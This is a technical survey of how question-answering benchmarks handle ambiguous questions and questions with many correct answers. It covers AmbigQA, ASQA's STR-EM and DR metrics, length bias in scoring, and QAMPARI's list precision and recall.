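Min and colleagues report that over half of NQ-open's questions are ambiguous. Their annotators found several answers for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions, but only 47% of the much larger training set, so the share for all 14,042 questions is just under half. The training figure is probably too low because each training question had only one annotator. The test figure may overstate how often ordinary queries are ambiguous, because a question entered NQ-open's test set if any of five annotators had found a short answer, which favours questions that annotators disagree about.

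Some of the readings are also doubtful. AmbigQA gives three answers to "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for different years between 2014 and 2017. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) consider this question unambiguous, because "latest" has one answer at any given time. They also reject questions whose readings are two parts of one request, such as when and where the Winter Olympics began. But if the sample of 100 is representative, excluding every time-dependent or multi-part question would lower the development figure only from 51% to about 43%.

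The definition of ambiguity matters more. Lee, Park and colleagues labelled 414 AmbigQA questions ambiguous. They labelled another 206 unambiguous, though earlier work had counted them as ambiguous. By contrast, editors who checked questions with several recorded readings for *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) rejected only 1.5% as unambiguous. These editors could see the readings and didn't have to decide whether the answers contradicted each other.

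An automated search found far fewer alternative answers. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) had five search models answer 49,938 questions repeatedly, then had four other models check whether the evidence supported answers that differed from the gold answer. They found valid alternatives for 19.0% of all questions. The rate was 27.6% for questions from MuSiQue and about 13% for the rest, which came from Natural Questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses any reading that none of the search models chose.

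Even an ambiguous question may have one reading that most people would assume. Min and colleagues examined 15 cases in which a model had given only one of several correct answers. In four, the model's answer was arguably the most likely one, such as a song's well-known performer rather than its obscure writer. In the other 11, they saw no good reason to prefer one answer over the others.

People agreed on a reading far more often in *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 173 questions about company filings, each with two correct answers. One question is about Meta's operating income, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. Five annotators who saw only the question and a passage recorded the same answer for 93% of the items they checked, and fewer than 8% reported noticing a second answer.

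"Over half" is therefore best understood as the share of questions for which a careful searcher can find a second answer. The share that people commonly ask with different meanings in mind is probably smaller, but none of these studies measures it directly.

### What one recorded reading does to a score

Suppose that 50 of 100 questions have one answer and the other 50 have two equally likely readings, but the annotators recorded an answer for only one of them. A system that knows every fact and picks a reading at random is marked right on the first 50 and, on average, on 25 of the others, so it scores 75 without making a factual error.

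If the annotators usually recorded the more obvious reading, a system can score higher by choosing that reading too. Let a be the share of ambiguous questions, r the probability that the annotators recorded the commoner of two readings, and s the probability that the system chooses it. If the system knows every fact and the choices are independent, its expected score out of 100 is

$$100\,\big[(1 - a) + a\,(rs + (1 - r)(1 - s))\big]$$

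The table compares four systems on the same 100 questions:

| System | Readings equally likely to be recorded | Commoner reading recorded 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every fact, picks at random | 75 | 75 |
| Knows every fact, picks the commoner reading 90% of the time | 75 | 91 |
| Knows every fact, always picks the commoner reading | 75 | 95 |
| Knows 90% of the facts, always picks the commoner reading | 67.5 | 85.5 |

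In the last column, the system that knows less scores 10.5 points higher than the one that knows every answer but picks at random. A model can learn the annotators' preferences from a benchmark's training questions. Reinforcement learning can strengthen these preferences because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a reward based on one gold answer penalises valid alternatives. Choosing the most likely reading is useful to people who ask questions, but the points it earns don't measure factual knowledge.

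NQ-open's test set reduces the problem by accepting any of its annotators' answers, an average of 1.8 per question. When Min and colleagues accepted only the first answer, their system's exact-match score fell from 42.2 to 31.1. On the development questions, which average 1.2 answers, it fell from 42.0 to 38.8. Some of the additional answers only reword the first one, so ambiguity accounts for only part of these drops.

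FinInteract shows how much a score can depend on which reading of a question is used. Wang, Kwok and colleagues labelled one reading of each question as the default, which they expected non-experts to assume, and the other as the intended one. With retrieved text, the same GPT-4o replies scored 37.0% against the default answers and 12.1% against the intended ones. Wang and colleagues take the lower figure as the model's true competence, but about 49% of the replies were correct under one of the two readings. The labels are also debatable. For Meta, the default is the figure for a single segment, although many people would expect the company's total. The five annotators chose the default reading only 66% of the time.

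### What the remedies reward and cost

The table's second column gives the score on the same 100 questions for the system that has all the facts and picks one of two readings at random.

| Scoring rule | Score | What it rewards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one recorded answer | 75 | Matching the annotators' reading | Correct answers count as wrong |
| Accept any reading | 100 | Knowing the answer to one reading | Annotators must find every reading |
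| Date the question | 78 | Answering for the stated date | Most ambiguities remain |
| Remove ambiguous questions | 100, on 50 questions | Answering clear questions | The test resembles real queries less |
| Credit a clarifying question | 75 without asking, 100 after asking | Asking and using the reply | The test needs a simulated user |
| Require every reading | 83 | Finding all the readings | Valid readings missing from the list count as wrong |

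**Accepting any reading** suits tests of factual recall because it doesn't penalise a model for choosing one plausible reading over another. Ambiguous questions can still be harder than unambiguous ones, even though a model has more ways to be right. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), every model scored much higher on unambiguous questions, although the scorer used the best match among all plausible answers. The rule's main weakness is that it can't detect when a model misunderstands the user. An answer can be marked correct even if it gives the wrong figure to a user who wanted Meta's total income.

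**Dating the question** is easy but has limited benefit. The 78 in the table assumes that 13% of the ambiguous questions depend on the time of asking, as in AmbigQA's sample. In *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024) had GPT-4o add background information to AmbigQA questions and told it that the date was January 2018. The average similarity of its answers to the gold answers rose only from 0.759 to 0.789. This is weak evidence about ambiguity, however, because 879 of the 1,000 questions had only one answer.

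**Removing ambiguous questions** makes a score easier to interpret, and SimpleQA's question-writing rules serve the same purpose. But removing them excludes many questions people really ask. If the remaining questions are easier, the average score will rise without any change in the model.

**Crediting a clarifying question** rewards the response closest to what a helpful person would give. If a user asks who *Catch Me If You Can* is based on, the model could ask whether they mean the 2002 film, the book or the musical. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* compared asking such a question with listing the answers to all readings. Three people judged each of 100 questions, and the majority preferred the clarifying question for 59% of them and the list for 33%.

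A model shouldn't get full credit just for asking a clarifying question, though. In FinInteract, GPT-5 could search for information and ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the intended reading. It asked at least one question in 98.8% of cases but gave the intended answer in only 20.2%. When the researchers told it the intended reading, it scored 95.4%. The interactive format probably accounts for part of the gap, since people using it scored only 30% on 50 of the questions.

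**Requiring every reading** rewards thoroughness, and ASQA does the same for paragraph-long answers. A model that gives one correct answer still gets partial credit, which is why the random picker scores 83. But the score depends on how complete the list of readings is. Tang and colleagues found missing readings, duplicate readings and factual errors in AmbigQA, and corrected them in a set of 100 questions. When asked to list every plausible answer, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 46.9 on 1,000 original AmbigQA questions and 68.5 on the corrected set. The two sets contain different questions, so better annotations may not explain the whole increase. Both scores count only the recorded answers that GPT-5.5 could also give when shown the matching disambiguation.

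### Do models notice ambiguity?

Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked whether it is, but rarely act on this in ordinary question answering. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models overwhelmingly answered directly instead of asking for clarification. Retrieved documents helped the models answer but made them even less likely to ask. GPT-5 asked often in FinInteract, but the instructions there offered asking as one of three possible actions. Models may therefore rarely ask in ordinary use more because of their instructions and training than because they can't see the ambiguity.

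Many automatic detectors sample several answers from a model and treat variety as a sign of ambiguity. This method can flag incompatible answers, such as "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" for "What is the capital of Georgia?", but it can also flag answers that are all correct, such as "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" for "Where is the Colosseum?" Answers can also vary because the model is guessing.

Lee, Park and colleagues tested such detectors with the language model Qwen2.5-14B. A method based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, had an F1 of 49.7 for identifying ambiguous questions but only 2.4 for unambiguous ones, so it labelled nearly everything ambiguous. Their own detector, which looks for contradictions between the answers, scored 61.3 and 85.7. It has an advantage because they trained it on questions labelled by their own definition of ambiguity, but the entropy method did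 too badly for that to explain the result.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 measures of uncertainty on 539 sets of questions. Each set has a question with one answer, a question with several valid answers and a question that needs clarification. When a question had several valid answers, the models' replies varied, and the measures treated correct answers like errors. When a question needed clarification, the models tended to settle on one reading and answer consistently, so they appeared confident. The variation in a model's answers is therefore not enough to tell whether a question is ambiguous.

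Ambiguous questions are somewhat easier to identify by adding a clarification and measuring how much the model's uncertainty falls. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), Llama 3 8B was about equally uncertain on ambiguous questions (1.87) and on questions where it lacked knowledge (1.90). On average, clarification reduced its uncertainty by 37% on the ambiguous questions and by 24% on the others. The 24% drop is large enough that some individual questions will be hard to classify.

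A model may also fail to detect an ambiguity because it has learned only one of the answers. For example, Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*, and Scarlett Johansson voiced it in the 2016 version. A model that has learned only about the later film cannot give both answers. Tang and colleagues therefore test whether a detector can identify when the model has learned at least two of the answers, and most of the existing methods they tried did little better than chance.

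## Long answers to ambiguous questions: what ASQA measures

ASQA (Answer Summaries for Questions which are Ambiguous) requires a paragraph that answers every recorded reading of a question and explains why the answers differ, because a list of answers alone can confuse the user. For example, someone who asks who ruled France in 1830 and gets two names still doesn't know that a revolution replaced one king with the other.

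This makes ASQA unusual among long-answer datasets, because a scorer can check the text for specific facts. But the score that most recent papers report covers only the first half of the task. It measures whether the short answers appear somewhere in the text, so a model can score well without explaining anything.

### From a list of readings to a paragraph

Stelmakh and colleagues started with the 7,207 AmbigQA questions that at least one annotator had found ambiguous, some with as many as 46 readings. They dropped 417 questions with more than six readings, because so many would be hard to cover in one coherent paragraph, and another 474 because the people writing the answers doubted the recorded readings. That left 6,316 questions with two to six readings each, split into 4,353 for training, 948 for development and 1,015 for testing.

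Twenty-seven native English speakers wrote the answers. Before starting, they practised on three questions, went through their mistakes in a video session and took a five-question exam. For each question, they saw the recorded readings and short answers, the Wikipedia pages that AmbigQA's annotators had visited and, for 45% of the readings, a relevant passage. If they added a fact, they had to supply the Wikipedia passage it came from. Each development and test question has two of these reference answers, and each training question has one.

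Two ASQA reference answers to the same question have an average ROUGE-L of 49.6 when scored against each other, compared with 16.9 for ELI5. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that ASQA questions have better-defined right answers, but caution that both writers worked from the same list of interpretations, which may inflate the agreement. The writing tool also displayed a warning whenever a recorded short answer was missing from the text, so both writers nearly always included the same names and dates.

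### STR-EM, Disambig-F1 and DR

Despite its name, string exact match (STR-EM) is a containment test. For each question, it is the share of recorded readings whose short answer appears in the model's text. Let N be the number of questions, nₖ the number of readings of question k, aₖ the model's text and Yₖᵢ the accepted wordings of the answer to reading i. Then

$$\text{STR-EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\text{Contain}(a_k, Y_{ki})$$

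Disambig-F1 is meant to check that the text also connects each answer to the right reading of the question. RoBERTa, a small language model trained on SQuAD 2.0, receives the generated paragraph and the rewritten question for one reading, and extracts a short answer from the paragraph. The scorer calculates the token F1 between this answer and the gold answer, then averages over readings and questions as for STR-EM. A paragraph that names both French kings but gives no dates should score poorly, because it doesn't show which king ruled when.

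The overall score, DR, is the geometric mean of Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L, where ROUGE-L compares the text with whichever reference answer it matches better:

$$\text{DR} = \sqrt{\text{Disambig-F1} \times \text{ROUGE-L}}$$

T5 with five retrieved passages had a Disambig-F1 of 26.4 and a ROUGE-L of 43.0 on the development questions, so its DR was √(26.4 × 43.0) ≈ 33.7.

Because DR is a geometric mean, a high score on one measure can't make up for a very low score on the other. As a baseline, Stelmakh and colleagues scored a text that simply repeats the question eight times, which had a ROUGE-L of 15.3 and a Disambig-F1 of 0.2. Its DR was 1.5, whereas an ordinary average would be 7.8. ROUGE-L is also a poor guide to the facts in more realistic answers. T5 without documents and a raw passage retrieved by DPR had similar ROUGE-L scores, 33.5 and 33.8, but their STR-EM scores were 10.3 and 30.1.

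### Scoring one answer by hand

One ASQA question asks who won the mayoral race in St Petersburg, Florida. T5 was given retrieved text with the correct 2017 result, but wrote that Rick Kriseman won in 2016 and Rick Baker in 2017. It also wrote that Kriseman defeated Baker in 2017 with 51.62% of the vote.

| Reading | Recorded answer | Found in T5's text? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 race | Rick Kriseman | Yes |
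| The 2013 race | Rick Kriseman | Yes |
| The 2009 race | Bill Foster | No |

Two of the three answers appear, so STR-EM is 67%. But there was no election in 2016, and the paragraph contradicts itself about 2017 and never mentions 2013. T5 gets credit for the 2013 race only because the same man won another race. A person checking the paragraph could accept its answer to at most one reading of the question.

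Disambig-F1 can only partly catch such errors. If the reading model picked "Rick Baker" as the winner in 2017, the answer would still get a token F1 of 0.5 for the shared first name.

STR-EM can even give credit to a text that doesn't address the question. Asked when "under God" was added to the US Pledge of Allegiance, T5 produced a short history of the pledge that never mentions the phrase. The text still scores 40% because it includes the date of the pledge's latest change, 14 June 1954, which is the recorded answer to two of the question's five readings. On the question about mayors, the reply "Rick Kriseman and Bill Foster" would score 100%, though it doesn't tell the user who won which race.

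### Longer answers score higher

STR-EM and Disambig-F1 both measure recall. Adding words to a text can raise its STR-EM score but never lower it, because the new words may include another recorded answer and can't remove one already there.

Stelmakh and colleagues tested this unintentionally. One of their baselines returned the unedited top Wikipedia passage from JPR, a retriever designed for questions with several answers. Another gave that passage to T5 and had it write an answer.

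| | Raw passage | T5's answer from one passage |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 196.8 | 63.0 |
| STR-EM | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| Disambig-F1 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 30.5 | 40.3 |
| DR | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| Readings a person could answer from the text | 36.1 | 25.7 |
| Overall preference in blind comparisons | 37.8 | 41.1 |

The last two rows come from a human study of 45 questions. The raw passage contained more of the answers, so its higher STR-EM was accurate. But the judges liked the passage and T5's answer about equally, presumably because the passage was three times as long and wasn't written to answer the question. T5's answer scores slightly higher on DR because ROUGE-L penalises the passage for its length.

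Five raw passages scored about 45 on Disambig-F1, while the answers T5 wrote from them scored 26.4. Stelmakh and colleagues take this gap as a sign that T5 lost information or contradicted its sources. That is probably partly right, but the passages were also several times longer, which gave them more room to include an answer. The passages even scored higher than answers written by people who had searched for the information themselves, which scored 39.0.

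In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) give figures for much longer texts. They used ASQA in a benchmark for answers with citations and measured the share of recorded answers that appeared in the retrieved text. A system that returned this text unedited would get that share as its STR-EM score.

| Text returned as the answer | Approximate words | STR-EM |
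|---|---|---|
| First two sentences of the top passage | under 100 | 18.9 |
| Top passage | 100 | 35.1 |
| Top five passages | 500 | 56.8 |
| Top 100 passages | 10,000 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT's answer from five passages | 40 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4's answer from 20 passages | 34 | 44.4 |

Even modest differences in answer length can distort comparisons. Given five passages, ChatGPT averaged 40 words per answer and scored 40.4, while a later version given the same number averaged 25 words and scored 36.1. The later version may have been just as good at finding the answers. Without any documents, ChatGPT scored 38.2, only 2.2 points less than with five passages, but its answers averaged 61 words. If the answers had been equally long, retrieval would probably have shown a larger benefit.

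Some papers report a second figure to show the effect of answer length. *OptiSet* (2026) reports token F1 alongside containment on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) reports the number of words in its ASQA answers. A word count is easy to report, and an STR-EM score is hard to interpret without one. The reference answers are about 65 words long, which is a sensible target length.

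### What an invented reading costs

Suppose a model correctly names both French kings but falsely adds that a third ruled for a week between them. STR-EM stays at 100% because both recorded answers are still in the text. Disambig-F1 falls only if the extra king causes the reading model to extract a wrong answer.

ROUGE-L does fall, but only because the false claim adds words that don't match the reference. Suppose the model's answer and the reference each have 65 words, 32 of which match in order. ROUGE-L is then 2 × 32/(65 + 65), or 49.2%. If the invented king adds 20 words, none of which match, it drops to 2 × 32/(85 + 65), or 42.7%. With Disambig-F1 unchanged at 40, DR falls from 44.4 to 41.3. A true and useful 20-word sentence would lower DR by the same amount if none of its words matched the reference.

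Scoring the answers as a set is much stricter. Two correct answers and an invented one have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so the F1 that AmbigQA uses falls from 100 to 80. In the version used in *A²Search*, even giving one answer in two wordings halves the precision. But this scoring requires a list of separate answers, which a paragraph doesn't provide.

### How people score without the list

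The people who wrote ASQA's reference answers scored 98.4 on STR-EM, but they had the recorded answers in front of them and a tool that warned them when they left one out. Their score is therefore not a good estimate of human ability.

For a fairer comparison, Stelmakh and colleagues gave people 200 of the development questions without the notes. These writers, who had no special training and had to search for the readings themselves, scored 51.8 on STR-EM.

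Different wording explains little of the drop. In the human study, judges checked which readings a person could answer from each text. The figure for these writers was 52.7%, almost the same as their STR-EM, so they had left out about half of the recorded readings. A more careful search would probably have found some of these, since AmbigQA's own annotators often missed readings too. Others may have seemed too unlikely to mention.

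In blind comparisons, judges still gave these answers 74.4% of the available points, compared with 88.9% for the reference answers and at most 41.1% for any automatic system. An answer can therefore be good for most readers while covering only half of a fixed list, and STR-EM partly measures agreement with that list.

An untrained person with a search engine achieves an STR-EM of about 52, so a model with that score should not be described as only half as good as people.

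### Does DR agree with human judgment?

Stelmakh and colleagues report a correlation of 99.4 (out of 100) between Disambig-F1 and the share of readings that people could answer from the text, and one of 95.2 between DR and people's overall preference. These figures are inconclusive because they rest on only 45 questions and six sets of answers, and the researchers themselves were the judges.

Each correlation is calculated from six pairs of averages, one pair for each set of answers. People could answer 8.4% of the readings using what T5 wrote without documents, and 94.3% using the reference answers. Almost any sensible measure would rank these two sets correctly, and such extreme cases largely determine a correlation across six points.

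Among the three systems that used retrieval, DR and the judges disagreed:

| System | DR | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with five passages | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| T5 with one passage | 29.2 | 41.1 |
| Raw JPR passage | 28.1 | 37.8 |

The system with the highest DR ranked last in the judges' preferences. But each system took part in only 45 comparisons, so the preference figures have a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way, and the whole difference in preference amounts to two comparisons. The study is good evidence that DR can distinguish a person's answer from a weak model's, but it provides hardly any evidence that a lead of two or three points in DR means better answers.

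Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, ran a harder test by comparing scores for individual answers. People rated the correctness and informativeness of 343 answers to 50 ASQA questions, written by seven language models. The overall rank correlations with these ratings were far lower:

| Scoring method | Correlation with human ratings |
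|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, with detailed criteria | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 42.0 |
| STR-EM | 41.4 |
| Claude 3.5 as judge | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 as judge | 32.4 |
| Disambig-F1 | 23.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 11.4 |

Some of the drop is expected, because averaging over many questions removes noise that affects single answers. The ranking of the metrics is more informative. Simple string matching (STR-EM) did about as well as GPT-4o with basic instructions, and better than Disambig-F1, which was supposed to be the more principled measure. Both components of DR did worse than STR-EM, which DR leaves out. However, STR-EM's correlation ranged from 10.4 to 57.0 depending on which model wrote the answers, so it is far from dependable.

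Using a model judge doesn't remove the effect of length either. Xian and colleagues found that the judges were less likely than people to give a long answer a low score. On ASQA, Claude 3.5's scores rose with length, while ROUGE-L scores fell.

### How researchers use ASQA now

Many recent papers keep STR-EM, often under a different name, and drop or play down the other measures. Gao and colleagues call it "EM recall" and leave out the score based on a reading model because they found it "not as stable". *Covering the Unseen* (2026), which uses the 948 development questions, shortens STR-EM to "EM" in its tables, which a reader could easily confuse with ordinary exact match.

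Other papers leave out STR-EM. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, measured correctness on ASQA only by word overlap. Mistral 7B scored far higher than Llama 3 8B on BLEU (45.3 against 23.6), but the two were nearly level on ROUGE-L (30.3 and 30.6). Neither metric measures how many of the recorded answers a model gave.

The table shows how scores with similar names have developed. The first four measure essentially the same thing, and the last two do not.

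| Source | Model | Name of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022 | T5 with five passages | STR-EM | 41.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 with 20 passages | EM recall | 44.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | EM recall | 44.1 |
| Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | EM | 42.0 |
| Yan and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Adjusted EM | 66.2 |
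| Yan and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adjusted EM | 70.5 |

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) report the third result in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*. It was the highest among the models they prompted without further training. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report the fourth in *Disco-RAG*. Their method analyses how retrieved passages relate to one another before the model writes an answer.

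Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, does little better than the much smaller T5 from 2022, and its DR is slightly lower, at 32.8 against 33.7. But T5, unlike Llama, was trained on ASQA's own examples, so it had learned how long the answers should be, how they are worded and which kinds of interpretations they cover. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good at explaining ambiguous questions.

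The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Disco-RAG raised STR-EM by only 3.1 points over standard retrieval, from 37.3 to 40.4, but it raised DR by 9.2 points, from 23.4 to 32.6.

#### Scores that depend on the retrieved passages

The last two results in the table come from *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which divides the 948 questions into 610 that the retrieved passages could answer and 338 that they could not. Its adjusted score measures correct answers to the first group and also accounts for whether the model decided to answer or decline. The jump from 44 to 70 in the table therefore does not measure progress.

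Yan and colleagues also checked each fact in the answers against the five retrieved passages. The passages didn't support 38.0% of the facts from GPT-5.5 or 40.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. An unsupported fact may still be true, since these models can recall many facts without looking them up. But a check for recorded answers scores a fact the same whether it came from a passage or from memory.

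When a second model first mapped which passages supported which answers, the share of unsupported facts fell to 7.2% for GPT-5.5 and 5.8% for Claude, but adjusted EM also fell by about five points for each. Someone who wants verifiable answers would probably prefer the new versions, though they rank lower on correctness.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses ASQA mainly to test this kind of support. It counts the sentences that a model wrote itself rather than copied from a passage, and has a judge check them. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained with a new method, its error rate on these sentences fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell because the model wrote more supported sentences, up from 1.8 to 2.5 per answer, while the number of unsupported ones stayed at 0.10.

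## List questions: scoring many correct answers at once

A list question has many correct answers under a single reading. For example, a full answer to "Who directed the films that Eric Newman produced?" names every director, so a model that names only one has left out most of the answer. Naming one answer may be enough for an ambiguous question such as "Who ruled France in 1830?", because the person asking may want only one of the two kings.

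The question about Newman comes from QAMPARI. To answer it, a system has to find each film and then its director, and these facts are spread over many Wikipedia passages.

### How QAMPARI's lists were built

Amouyal and colleagues generated most of the questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as two entities joined by a relation, such as "Barack Obama, received award, Nobel Peace Prize." They picked 135 common relations and wrote a question template for each, such as "Who received the award X?" Filling in the templates produced about 1.4 million questions with at least five answers each.

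Some questions, like the one about Newman, chain two relations. Others ask for the overlap of two lists, such as films that one person produced and another directed. A smaller group takes its answers from the rows of Wikipedia tables such as "List of nuclear whistleblowers".

A system that searches Wikipedia can find an answer only if the text states it, so for each answer a program looked on one entity's page for a sentence that mentioned the other. Such a sentence doesn't always support the answer. For example, the page on *The Goonies* mentions Steven Spielberg several times, but mostly not as a screenwriter. A second program, trained to judge whether one text implies another, removed 70% of these false matches, along with 7.5% of the true ones. Amouyal and colleagues kept a question if at least 80% of its answers passed and between 5 and 200 remained. For the development and test questions,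 crowd workers then checked 30,259 answers against the Wikipedia pages, confirmed 96.6% of them and reworded the questions in natural English.

A few very long lists raise the average to 13 answers, nearly twice the median. Of the questions, 20% have more than 15 answers and 3.5% have more than 50.

### Precision, recall and F1 over a list

With n gold answers, m different answers from the model and c matches between them, precision, recall and their harmonic mean are

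$$P = \frac{c}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2c}{m + n}$$

Suppose a question has 13 gold answers and a model returns eight names. Six are correct, two are wrong, and seven gold answers are missing. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/13 ≈ 0.46, and F1 is 12/21 ≈ 0.57.

QAMPARI's reported scores are averages over questions, so a question with five answers counts as much as one with 50. The average F1 also can't be calculated from the average precision and recall. One system in the original study had a recall of 47.9 and a precision of 28.2, which would give an F1 of 35.5, but its reported F1 was 30.5.

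### Recall-5 and the missing seven

Many papers replace ordinary recall with recall-5, which gives full recall to any reply with at least five correct answers. Gao and colleagues introduced it in their ALCE benchmark because users often want only a few examples. This suits someone looking for a film to watch, but not someone who needs every drug approved for a condition.

In the example above, recall-5 is 1, so the seven missing answers no longer affect the score. The table compares that reply with two others to the same question:

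| Reply, with 13 gold answers | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 using recall-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 names, all correct | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 8 names, 6 correct | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 15 names, 13 correct | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Under recall-5, a model gets full recall once it gives five correct names, even if the question has more than 15 answers and the model has left out over two thirds of them. If it has given no wrong names by then, another name can't raise its score and may lower it. A reply that stops after five correct names therefore scores higher than one that gives the whole list plus two wrong names.

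Recall-5 does reduce one problem in Gao and colleagues' set-up. QAMPARI's lists come from an August 2021 copy of Wikipedia, but the systems in that set-up searched a copy from December 2018. A film released in 2020 may be on the gold list but not in the corpus, and ordinary recall would penalise a system for failing to find it.

### When the gold list is wrong

If a correct answer is missing from the gold list, a model that gives it loses precision. Suppose the two names marked wrong among the eight were correct but missing from the list. The full list would then have 15 answers, and the model's precision would be 1, its recall 0.53 and its F1 0.70 instead of 0.57.

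Such gaps are likely in QAMPARI because its construction removed any answer that failed the passage check from the gold list, even if the answer was true. One of the researchers spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions looking for more correct answers, and found at least one for 70% of the questions and an average of 3.1 per question. If these questions had about 13 recorded answers each, like the rest of the set, their gold lists had been missing nearly a fifth of the known correct answers.

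Adding the missing answers raised the precision of four systems by five to six points and their F1 by two to four. The ranking did not change, and Amouyal and colleagues conclude that the original lists are safe for comparing models. But the four systems were two designs, each trained in two ways, and most of the names they returned were wrong even by the longer lists. Gaps in the lists matter more for a better model. A model that returned every known answer would have a precision of only about 81% against the original lists.

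Gold lists can also contain answers that don't belong. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) combines Wikipedia category names into 3,357 queries that imply "and", "or" or "not", such as 1990s buddy action films that are not comedies. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) checked the answers to 100 of these by hand. One gold list for 2023 action comedies and recent superhero comedies included *Hitman's Wife's Bodyguard*, a 2021 film. Other answers were debatable, such as *Madame Bovary* as an 1850s book on social psychology. Scales and colleagues removed debatable answers from both the gold list and the model's reply so that they didn't affect the score. They estimate that at least a third of the apparent errors in an earlier study were due to wrong or debatable gold answers.

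*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) avoids incomplete answer lists by using 50,000 invented entities, each with a stated set of attributes, so that a program can compute every correct answer. Because the entities are invented, such a test can only measure how well a system searches documents about them, not what a model knows about the world.

#### Matching item by item

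Every item on a list needs its own aliases. If the scorer doesn't recognise an alias, it counts both a wrong answer and a missing one. In the example with eight names, failing to recognise one of the six correct names lowers F1 from 0.57 to 0.48. A scorer that recognises each correct name 95% of the time will recognise all 13 names on a perfect list only about half the time.

A model judge can handle differences in wording, but it tends to approve a whole list if most of it looks plausible. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) therefore first pairs each returned item with at most one gold item, by word overlap, and then has a judge check each pair separately. A returned item without a partner counts as wrong, so a model can't earn credit twice by giving the same name in two forms. The pairing can fail when a correct answer shares no words with the gold item. For example, the program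 may pair "Peking" with some city other than "Beijing", and the judge will then reject it.

### From the first systems to search agents

The best system in the original QAMPARI study had an F1 of 32.8. The table shows three versions of T5 trained on QAMPARI and Natural Questions, and an InstructGPT model without such training:

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Questions with at least 80% of answers found |
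|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 200 passages read separately, keyword search | 47.9 | 28.2 | 30.5 | 31.2% |
| T5, 200 passages read separately, DPR | 34.1 | 44.8 | 32.4 | 15.0% |
| T5, 50 passages read together, keyword search | 26.9 | 37.7 | 29.7 | 7.4% |
| InstructGPT, 15 passages | 20.0 | 22.8 | 18.8 | 5.8% |
| InstructGPT, closed-book | 12.9 | 17.4 | 13.8 | 1.9% |

The three T5 systems are within three points of each other on F1, but the first found nearly twice as many of the answers as the third. Someone who wants a complete list and can weed out mistakes would prefer the first, and someone who can't check the names would prefer the second.

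Newer results show why recall should be reported with precision. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at Databricks gave models a search tool and measured the share of QAMPARI's gold answers in their replies. Claude Opus 4.6 found 58.6% and GPT-5 found 44.4%. A T5 system from 2022 had higher recall than GPT-5, but nearly three quarters of the names it returned were wrong. The corpora also differ, since the Databricks test left out every document without a gold answer, which should make searching easier.

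Databricks' own model found 47.8% of the answers in one attempt and 60.8% when it combined 20 attempts. A single search evidently stops well before finding all the answers the model could find.

### High F1, incomplete lists

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to gather answers from the open web. One of its 900 questions asks which US states had fewer than one death per 100 million vehicle miles in at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2005. Most of the questions need a list, though some have a single answer. The paper reports both F1 and the share of replies that were fully correct, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had an F1 of 81.9, but only 66.1% of its replies were fully correct. Another 10.3% had every answer plus at least one wrong one, 13.7% had only some of the answers, and 10.0% had none.

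Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to two opposite faults. Agents either find most of a list but miss its obscure members, or find all of it and then add names that don't belong.

Scores have risen quickly since then. LLM Stats' *DeepSearchQA* page lists Claude Opus 4.8 at an F1 of 93.1, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page lists Kimi K3 at 95.0 in July 2026. Even an F1 of 95 doesn't guarantee complete lists, because a model that left one item out of every ten-item list would still score about 95.

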